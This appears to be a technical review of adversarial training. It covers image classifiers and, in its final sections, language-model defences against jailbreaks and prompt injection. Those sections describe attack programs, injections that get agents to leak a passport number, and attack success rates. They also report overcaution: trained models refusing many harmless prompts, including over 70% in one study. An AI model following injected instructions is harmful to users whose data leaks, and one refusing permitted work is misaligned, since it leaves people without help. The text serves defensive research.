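| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no extra images | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-82-8, real and synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
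| Synthetic images only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 500 million samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks differ in size and training method, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the first row and the others to more data. But the gains, about six points in standard accuracy and more than 20 in robust accuracy, are much larger than any new objective alone has produced on this dataset.

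The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because this model never trained on a real CIFAR-10 image, although the generators had learned from real ones. For the largest model, three generators each supplied 100 million different images, and training used each set 1.5 to 2 times.

Image quality matters as well as quantity. Researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's activations on generated and real images. An FID of zero means that these statistics match exactly. Bartoldson's group used generators with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54, and additional images from the worst of them were much less useful.

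### How to divide a computing budget

A trainer with a fixed budget can use it on a larger model or on more images. To find the best division, Bartoldson's group trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on datasets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, known as scaling laws. Their main formula can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E(1+F)^{\eta}$$

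where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. (The β here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last depends only on image quality, and no amount of computing can reduce it.

They estimated the main constants from 40 runs with the best generator, and the effect of image quality from three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generators they had left out.

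Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the model's size and D is the number of training images. With good images, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With images from the worst generator, a different method gave a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images for the same increase in compute, because adding poor images improves the model less.

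By this standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson's group used the same amount to train the WideResNet-82-8 in the table, which has 79 million parameters, and gained about one point of robust accuracy. The smaller model also takes less than a third as much computation to run. Someone who needs a still smaller model can halve the number of parameters and reach the same predicted loss with only about 10% more training computation, by using about 2.2 times as many images.

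The loss in these formulas is the TRADES loss, which combines standard and robust performance, so they do not predict standard accuracy separately. Standard accuracy appears to improve slowly at this level. Among the finished models, going from the WideResNet-82-8 to the best model added 2.1 points of robust accuracy but only 0.6 points of standard accuracy.

Larger models also do better when there are no extra training images. With PGD training on the original CIFAR-10 images, *Robust Alignment* reports 82.92% standard and 46.74% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18. A WideResNet-28-10 had about 4.5 points more standard accuracy and about 4 points more robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, using the larger model raised standard accuracy from 56.56% to 59.95% and robust accuracy from 25.02% to 27.27%.

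### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson's group predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced graphics processors. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to about a billion times more computing than they used for any model they trained.

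The ceiling is less certain than the advice on budgets. The main formula and a more complicated version of it both include a constant term, which sets a minimum loss. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the lowest loss at each budget, has no such term. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, although the main formula puts the minimum at 0.56. The group treat the three methods as broadly in agreement, which is true for choosing a model size. The methods differ on whether there is a ceiling at the level the formula gives, and the experiments are too small to settle the question.

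The laws also describe one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson's group concludes that progress will require better algorithms and architectures, which could change the laws' constants.

### When an alteration changes the right answer

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some permitted alterations turned one object into another. To check this, Bartoldson's group looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their best model misclassified. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

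The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, and GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming people would also correctly classify the 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The group counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters were right or if one was right with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the picture seemed to show a different object. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 correct out of the remaining 9,273).

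Only three people took part, all from the research team, and they knew what the study was for. Their average accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered images than on the altered ones, but they still got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. Some "invalid" images may therefore have been hard to recognise before the attack. An independent study with more people could produce a noticeably different count.

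The match between the human score of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could also be partly a coincidence, because the human score depends on which network the attacker targeted. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on standard ones.

These results may seem to conflict with the finding that CIFAR-10 classes lie more than 2ε apart. After an alteration of 0.031, a test image is still at least 0.189 (about six times ε) from every training image of another class, yet people sometimes see another class in it.

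The two findings are compatible because an altered photograph of a horse can look like a dog without being close to any actual photograph of a dog. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest labelled photograph could still answer "horse" and score well on the benchmark, but people would see a dog.

This matters for standard accuracy because the training attack can also create invalid images, as Bartoldson's group found in preliminary tests. The model is then trained to answer "horse" for a picture that no longer looks like a horse.

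### Smaller alterations for some images

One possible remedy is to vary ε, the maximum distance the attack may move an image, from one image to the next. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with cats below 0.50 and dogs above. If a training cat is at 0.48 and ε is 0.03, adversarial training trains the model to answer "cat" up to 0.51, although everything from 0.50 to 0.51 is a dog. An ε of 0.01 for this example would avoid the mistake, and cats further from the boundary could keep an ε of 0.03.

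Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from some examples than robustness requires, and proposed HAT to prevent this. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) objected to the usual definition of robust error, which rewards a model for giving the same output throughout the perturbation set even if the correct probabilities change there. Their alternative, SCORE, rewards the model for following those probabilities.

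*Robust Alignment* tests this more directly. It defines a boundary image as one that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with ε = 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the training perturbations of these images to that level or to zero hardly changed a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a suitable reduction also raised its standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images made the model much less robust.

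So attacking the images that are easiest to push across the boundary seems to help little. The full method, RAAT, alters those images less and adds a consistency loss. To compute this loss, the program attacks two differently cropped or coloured versions of an image and blends the results. The loss penalises differences between the model's output on this blend and the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

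The table gives the averages of three runs for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an older method that also uses a consistency loss but applies full-size alterations to every image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
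| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT improves on PGD training throughout the table, but Cons-AT already achieves most of that improvement. The remaining differences between the two are no larger than the variation between runs, about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The finding about boundary images is interesting as an explanation, but its practical benefit so far is small.

Published results also don't settle how to treat boundary images. HAT and MMA go easier on them, while GAIRAT gives them more weight. On CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* lists 59.19% standard and 23.75% robust accuracy for HAT, 60.60% and 18.40% for MMA, and 58.43% and 17.54% for GAIRAT. Both gentler methods score higher than GAIRAT on both measures, but MMA's robust accuracy is less than one percentage point higher.

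### Why a new objective needs a strong test

Several older objectives recover more standard accuracy but lose robustness that a PGD attack fails to reveal. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, retrained a number of them on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| Half of the loss from unaltered images | 87.34% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
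| Friendly adversarial training | 87.72% | 46.69% | 43.14% |
| SCORE | 87.72% | 42.73% | 32.70% |

Friendly adversarial training, which trains on weaker attacks, gains 3.4 points of standard accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy, a trade many deployers would accept. SCORE gains as much standard accuracy but loses 11.7 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice its loss under PGD. The SCORE figures come from a rival group's rerun, which may not have used the best settings for the method.

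Interpolated adversarial training, which trains on blends of images, also looked better in an early comparison than in later tests. In the early comparison, it reached 93.6% standard and 45.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently recovering most of the lost standard accuracy without extra data. In the 2025 tests with a WideResNet-32-10, it reached only 88.04% standard accuracy. It was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training under PGD (48.85% against 49.01%) but 3.9 points worse under AutoAttack.

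### Averaging two sets of parameters

Instead of asking one model to learn from altered and unaltered images together, a trainer can give the two jobs to separate copies and combine them. In the method that Wang and colleagues call Generalist, one copy gets standard training and the other adversarial training. After each update, the program adds a little of both to a third set of parameters:

$$\theta_{g}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{g}+0.001\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{std}}\big)$$

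The weight γ controls how much the adversarially trained copy contributes to the average. Starting at epoch 75 of 120, both copies regularly restart from the average so they don't drift too far apart. The trainer keeps only the averaged model, which is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

The extra copy adds only about 13% to the computation needed for training. Counted in forward passes as before, a standard update takes three and a ten-step PGD update about 23. The copy also requires more memory during training.

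The results, again under AutoAttack, are among the best without extra data:

| Dataset and network | PGD training: standard | PGD training: robust | Generalist: standard | Generalist: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32% | 46.11% | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% | 23.87% | 62.97% | 23.96% |
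| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74% | 25.64% | 66.66% | 26.86% |

Some of the PGD baselines look weak. On CIFAR-100, the larger network has lower standard accuracy than the smaller one. *Robust Alignment* reports 59.95% standard and 27.27% robust accuracy for PGD training of a similar WideResNet, perhaps because it keeps the most robust version from each run. Against that baseline, Generalist gains 6.7 points of standard accuracy instead of 8.9, and loses 0.4 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change of baseline reduces the wide network's gain in robust accuracy from 6.8 points to about two, but its gain in standard accuracy is still 3.5 points.

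The improvement in standard accuracy therefore looks real, but much of the reported gain in robustness may come from the baselines. Wang's group also prove a bound on the averaged model's error, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

A third copy can learn from ℓ2 alterations. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under the ℓ2 limit from 58.95% to 63.44%, but lowered standard accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy under the per-value limit by 2.3. The paper's "union" score averages the two robust accuracies, so it understates how well an attacker who can choose between the two kinds of alteration would do.

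### A model with a setting for robustness

Someone whose needs change over time may prefer a model that can change with them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a network that takes a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. For each training image, the program picks a value of λ and uses the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{standard}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

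Small added layers rescale the network's internal values according to λ, so the model learns to behave differently at each setting. After training, the operator can choose λ without retraining, including settings not used in training.

The method needs two sets of normalisation layers, as AdvProp does, with one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. With a single set, a network for SVHN house numbers stayed at about 62% robust accuracy and under 94% standard accuracy whether λ was 0.1 or 1. With two sets, one model covered this range:

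| Setting | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust | 94.43% | 62.16% |
| Most accurate | 97.07% | 37.32% |

These results were close to those of networks trained separately for each setting, and sometimes better. The robust accuracies were measured with a seven-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack might lower them. A 20-step attack led to the same conclusion about how the methods compare.

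By the break-even formula, the most robust setting makes fewer errors overall than the accurate setting if attackers alter more than 9.6% of inputs. An operator could use the accurate setting normally and raise λ during an attack, but someone must notice the attack first. An attacker who can influence λ, or who attacks while it is low, faces a less robust model. The choice of λ should therefore not depend on anything in the image that an attacker can change.

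One version also lets the operator adjust the network's width, for instance to save power on a phone. At three-quarters width on CIFAR-10, its most robust setting was 0.67 points more accurate on unaltered images and 1.34 points more robust than the most robust setting of a comparison network with adjustable width but no λ. At one-quarter width, robust accuracy was too low to be useful.

### Mixing the outputs of two models

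Another approach keeps a standard and a robust model and averages their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{standard}}+w\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the classes are cat and dog, w = 0.6, and all three pictures show cats.

| Picture | Standard model's probability of "cat" | Robust model's | Mixture's | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.62 | cat |
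| Altered, robust model confident | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | cat |
| Altered, robust model less confident | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.42 | dog |

The combined model classifies the unaltered picture correctly because the standard model's output outweighs the robust model's mistake. It also gets the second picture right, because the robust model's output outweighs that of the fooled standard model. It gets the third wrong because the robust model's confidence in the correct answer is too low to outweigh the standard model's high confidence in the wrong one.

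If an attacker has driven the standard model to complete certainty in the wrong class, the mixture is right only when

$$p_{\text{robust}}(\text{right})-p_{\text{robust}}(\text{wrong})>\frac{1-w}{w}$$

At w = 0.6 the robust model's lead must exceed 0.67, so with two classes it must give "cat" a probability above 0.83. At w = 0.5 or less, no lead is large enough and the attacker always wins. Raising w to 0.8 lowers the required probability to 0.625, and the mixture then classifies all three pictures correctly. But the mixture now gives "cat" a probability of only 0.51 on the unaltered picture, and it would repeat the robust model's mistake if that model gave the wrong class a slightly higher probability.

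Mixing therefore works best when the robust model is confident where it is right and unsure where it is wrong. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, adjusts the robust model's scores before mixing to increase this difference in confidence. According to Bunzel, it comes within 4.27 points of the best standard model, the smallest gap of any CIFAR-10 entry under the per-value limit, which means a standard accuracy of 95.23%. The mixture runs both networks, so it needs more computation for every picture.

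An attacker who knows about the mixture will run PGD on the mixture's loss. The standard model is easy to fool, so the attacker can put most of the effort into making the robust model less confident. At w = 0.6, the attacker only has to push the robust model's probability of "cat" below 0.83, while an attack on the robust model alone would have to push it below 0.5.

Suppose that under such an attack the robust model gives the correct class a probability above 0.83 on 62 of 100 pictures and between 0.5 and 0.83 on eight, and is wrong on the other 30. Its robust accuracy would be 70%, but the mixture's could be as low as 62%, though it might be slightly higher because the attacker has to fool both models with the same alteration.

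Testing only one component can miss this weakness. An attack on the robust model alone can make the mixture seem safer than it is, because the standard model may still classify the input correctly. The test needs to attack the final output, using gradients through both networks. It should also attack the unadjusted scores, because any adjustment that makes the robust model extremely confident can mask gradients, as multiplying the weights did in the earlier example.

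### ImageNet and image-text models

On ImageNet, a larger or more modern network has helped more than a new way of combining models. The 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues gives these results at ε = 4/255 under AutoAttack:

| Network | PGD training: standard | PGD training: robust | Generalist: standard | Generalist: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.48% | 35.88% |
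| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 68.92% | 39.60% |

Generalist raises the ResNet-50's standard accuracy by 1.5 points and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Using the wider network with PGD training instead raises them by 4.4 and 3.2 points. Each figure comes from 5,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 0.46-point gain in the wide network's standard accuracy could be due to chance.

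Other ImageNet models do considerably better. The 30 that Bunzel compared in 2026 average 46.69% robust accuracy. The highest standard accuracy among them is 81.48%, from a network by Singh and colleagues that combines ConvNeXt, a modern image architecture, with different first layers. That is about one point below the median of published models without extra data, but 9.5 points below the best.

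Standard and robust accuracy both remain low on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In tests reported in *Robust Alignment* (2026), RAAT raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 47.79% to 49.32% standard accuracy and from 20.00% to 21.30% robust accuracy. TRADES had higher standard accuracy (51.14%) but lower robust accuracy (20.02%) than RAAT.

Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions. They can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, and many chatbots use the image part of such a model to process pictures. In adversarial training, the attack alters a picture to weaken its match with the right caption. Developers can train a model this way from scratch or, with far less computation, fine-tune the image part of an existing model.

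Scale is the main obstacle to training from the start. Training the language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than a fortieth of that to make a ten-class model for 32-by-32-pixel images moderately robust. They note that other researchers doubt whether making such models robust is practical.

### Choosing a remedy

A trainer with enough computing time should start with unlabelled or good synthetic images and increase the model size and the dataset size together. If the finished model has to run on a small device, it makes sense to train a smaller network on more images, since halving its size requires only about 10% more training. If the synthetic images are poor, the computing time should be divided differently, and a better generator may help more than extra images from a bad one.

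When the data and network are fixed, Generalist is the most promising of these methods for recovering standard accuracy, since it adds little computation to training and none when the model is used. Friendly adversarial training is simpler and suits someone who can accept slightly less robustness. Making smaller alterations to boundary images is worth testing in a model that already uses a consistency loss, but the gain may be too small to notice.

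An adjustable model suits an operator who expects the threat level to change and can detect when it does. Mixing the outputs of two networks is better for an operator who needs the highest standard accuracy, has the resources to run both, and has someone who can attack the mixture properly before deployment.

Researchers have rarely tested these remedies together, and the gains will not simply add up. Extra data and weight averaging, for example, both reduce overfitting. Anyone combining remedies should add one at a time, measure standard accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy after each, and train the standard baseline on any extra data too.

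## Adversarial training of language models

Language models take in and produce text, so attacks on them and the resulting failures differ from those of image classifiers. An attacker can rewrite the whole input instead of shifting pixel values. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that someone has hidden in an email or web page it is reading.

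### No agreed ε

For images, 8/255 works as a common limit on the change to each pixel because such a small change rarely alters what a picture shows. Text has no comparable limit, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Researchers sometimes limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker may add, but many real attacks don't stay within such a limit.

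Most tests run a few specific attack programs against the language model and count how often they succeed. The share of attacks that fail is the counterpart of robust accuracy. Like robust accuracy, it is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because untested attacks may succeed more often.

Standard accuracy has two counterparts in language models. The first is the model's score on ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or MT-Bench, which grades conversation on a ten-point scale. The second is how often the model refuses harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

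### Training on attack prompts

The most direct method follows the image recipe closely:

1. Collect harmful requests, each with a refusal as the right response and a harmful answer as the wrong one.
2. Have people or a program look for wordings that make the current model give the harmful answer.
3. Update the model so that, for those wordings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
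4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
5. Repeat the search as the model changes.

Some developers search for attacks only once and train the model on the results. This takes less compute than repeating the search, but after a few updates the attacks no longer match the model's weaknesses.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) credits R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues, as the first method that reliably made large language models more robust in this way. R2D2's main drawback is the amount of computation step 2 requires. A gradient shows which direction would make the harmful answer more likely, but a small step in that direction doesn't lead to another word, so the program has to try many substitutions and run the model on each. R2D2 runs the model forwards 2,565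 times and computes five gradients to update a single attack.

### Altering the numbers inside the model

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attack can change those numbers by small amounts. Xhonneux's group therefore ran PGD on the embeddings, with ten steps and an ℓ2 limit for each token of between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average embedding's length. Their first method, CAT, minimises

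$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the first average, x is a harmful request, y is the refusal, ŷ is the harmful answer and δ is the alteration that PGD found to make ŷ more likely. The second average is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. The term with ŷ can fall without limit, and models in which it dominated stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore gives almost no reward for lowering this term beyond a cut-off.

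Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations in its training data. It trains the model to raise the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed factor relative to the original model. With the usual setting, β = 0.25, that factor is e², or about 7.4. Exceeding it raises the loss, so training is less likely to push the model towards refusing everything.

The table counts forward and backward passes, where a backward pass computes a gradient:

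| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

Training with R2D2 takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT.

Training on altered embeddings also helped against written attacks, even though an altered embedding usually matches no word. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, a program that searches for attacks in text. Their p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they compared only about four models.

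Latent adversarial training makes its alterations inside the network, to the values passed between layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered these values at four depths, with a separate ℓ2 limit at each. They expected this to work better because deeper layers represent more abstract features of the text.

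They combined these alterations with embedding attacks to train Llama3-8B, an openly available model. The success rate of the most effective of six attacks on the original model fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Simple refusal training without attacks had already reduced the attack success rate to 13.5% without lowering the MMLU score, so training with attacks accounts for only part of the improvement.

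On the older Llama2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so the pass count overstates the saving in computing time.

### Before and after on four models

Xhonneux's group tested their models with GCG and two other attack programs, AutoDAN and PAIR. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages:

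| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| with CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| with CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| with CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
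| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| with CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| with CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

(The published table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's text and settings identify it as CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%.)

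An attacker can try all three programs, so the highest success rate matters more than the average. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowers the average from 80.8% to 31.7%, but PAIR still succeeds 77.5% of the time. On Phi-3-Mini, PAIR succeeds 40% of the time after CAT, and the model refuses 14 of 40 harmless requests, up from one.

MMLU scores fall by only 0.6 to 3.6 points in the CAT and CAPO rows, but MT-Bench scores also fall in every one of those rows, by as much as 1.77 points for Zephyr.

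The break-even formula for images also applies to language models. Let L be the drop in harmless requests answered and G the drop in the PAIR success rate. For Phi-3-Mini with CAPO, L is 7.5 and G is 40, so the training prevents more failures than it causes if attacks make up more than about 16% of requests. With CAT, G is zero, so no share of attacks would justify the refusals. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than this, because the researchers wrote the harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones.

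These tests use only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the 99% for Zephyr can't be exact. Even zero successful attacks in 40 is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 requests about once in 18 tests.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama2-7B from 42.5% to 5%, but a later test did not reproduce this gain. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 32.5% for the original model and 30% for a released CAT model. Both groups used 40 requests from HarmBench, but not necessarily the same 40. Trainers should therefore retest a downloaded "robust" model before relying on published figures.

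### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhang and Birrell's group proposed WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacked examples with the highest losses. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), and WARDEN adjusts τ during training. When τ = 2, examples with losses of 1, 2 and 5 get 10%, 16% and 74% of the weight.

The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack and the share of harmless requests answered. One version of WARDEN learns τ gradually, and the other recalculates it at every step. MixAT, an earlier method, trains on both written and embedding attacks.

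| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 5.0% | 100% |
| | CAT, released model | 1.25% | 85% |
| | CAT, trained again | 6.25% | 100% |
| | CAT and WARDEN, learned | 0% | 65% |
| | CAT and WARDEN, recalculated | 4.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 85.6% | 100% |
| | CAPO, trained again | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO and WARDEN, recalculated | 12.1% | 47.5% |
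| | MixAT, released model | 1.25% | 97.5% |
| | MixAT and WARDEN, learned | 0% | 100% |

Llama3-8B already resisted most of these attacks, and the main effect of further training was fewer successful attacks but more unnecessary refusals. Two models trained with the same method, CAT, differ by 15 percentage points in the share of harmless requests they answer. Zephyr started with almost no resistance, and MixAT stopped nearly all the successful attacks while adding few unnecessary refusals.

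Superficial cues cause many of the unnecessary refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had partly learned to recognise blunt phrasing. Common benchmarks can miss this because they leave out the markers that chat software puts around a user's message. With those markers included, the model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

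*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar problem after training against a stronger attack. Its attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards it for attacks that work. Training against this attacker protected against more kinds of attack than training on fixed templates did. But the defended model refused over 70% of the harmless prompts that involved figurative language, fictional characters' privacy, or games and stories. The paper defends these refusals on the grounds that jailbreaks often use such framings. That many refusals may be acceptable in a banking assistant, but they would make the model of little use to a novelist.

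Refusing more often does not make a model safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The models differ in many ways, so training any one of them to refuse more harmful requests could still make it refuse more harmless ones. But the result shows that some developers' models distinguish harmful from harmless requests much better than others' do.

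*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to improve that separation by training a model to consider possible unsafe meanings before it answers, without letting them determine the response. The model also became more robust to attacks aimed at its reasoning.

### Does a larger model help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without safety training, larger language models were only sometimes more robust to attacks than smaller ones. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also often more robust to kinds of attack they had not been trained on.

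In the same experiments, attack success rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computing. If, for example, the attacker's computing had to grow only with the square root of the defender's, a developer could use 100 times as much computing for adversarial training and the attacker would need only ten times as much to succeed as often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, but the experiments don't establish whether it would disappear in models as large as today's leading ones.

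*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger versions took more computation to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not improve to the same extent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind tested successive versions of its much larger Gemini models from early 2024, and their resistance to prompt injection did not improve as much as their abilities. Better models were sometimes easier to attack because they follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's.

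### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection is the main attack that developers train deployed models to resist. It matters most for agents, models that can use tools such as email and a web browser. An agent has to read material from strangers to do its job, and a successful injection can make it send private data or money.

Google DeepMind used three stages to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. First, it generated varied conversations in which the model uses a tool and has access to invented private data. Next, it used automated attacks to find injected instructions that worked. Finally, for each successful attack, it produced a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on these responses. It also used reinforcement learning.

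The main tests measured how often an injection got the model to send a user's passport number to the attacker. The table gives the success rates of three automated attacks, each adapted to the model under test. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
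| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate falls from 89.4% to 42.1%, but the most successful attack on the calendar tool still works 94.6% of the time. Such defences have generally proved much weaker against adaptive attacks than tests with fixed attacks suggest. One fixed set of injections worked in 92% of cases on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, and the developers say that this figure alone would have misled them.

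In the calendar test, a written warning lowered the attack success rate more than the training did. When the developers told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, the TAP success rate was 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and the developers expect it to work less well against more complex attacks.

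Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models, putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and ignoring them. Its report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. By itself, Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the injections, compared with 13.8% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Improved safeguards, including separate programs that scan incoming material, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%, a larger drop than the one between the two models.

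Anthropic describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 50 emails costs almost nothing, although real attempts aren't independent.

Results from 2026 are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser result is encouraging but limited, since a model that failed in 2% of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time.

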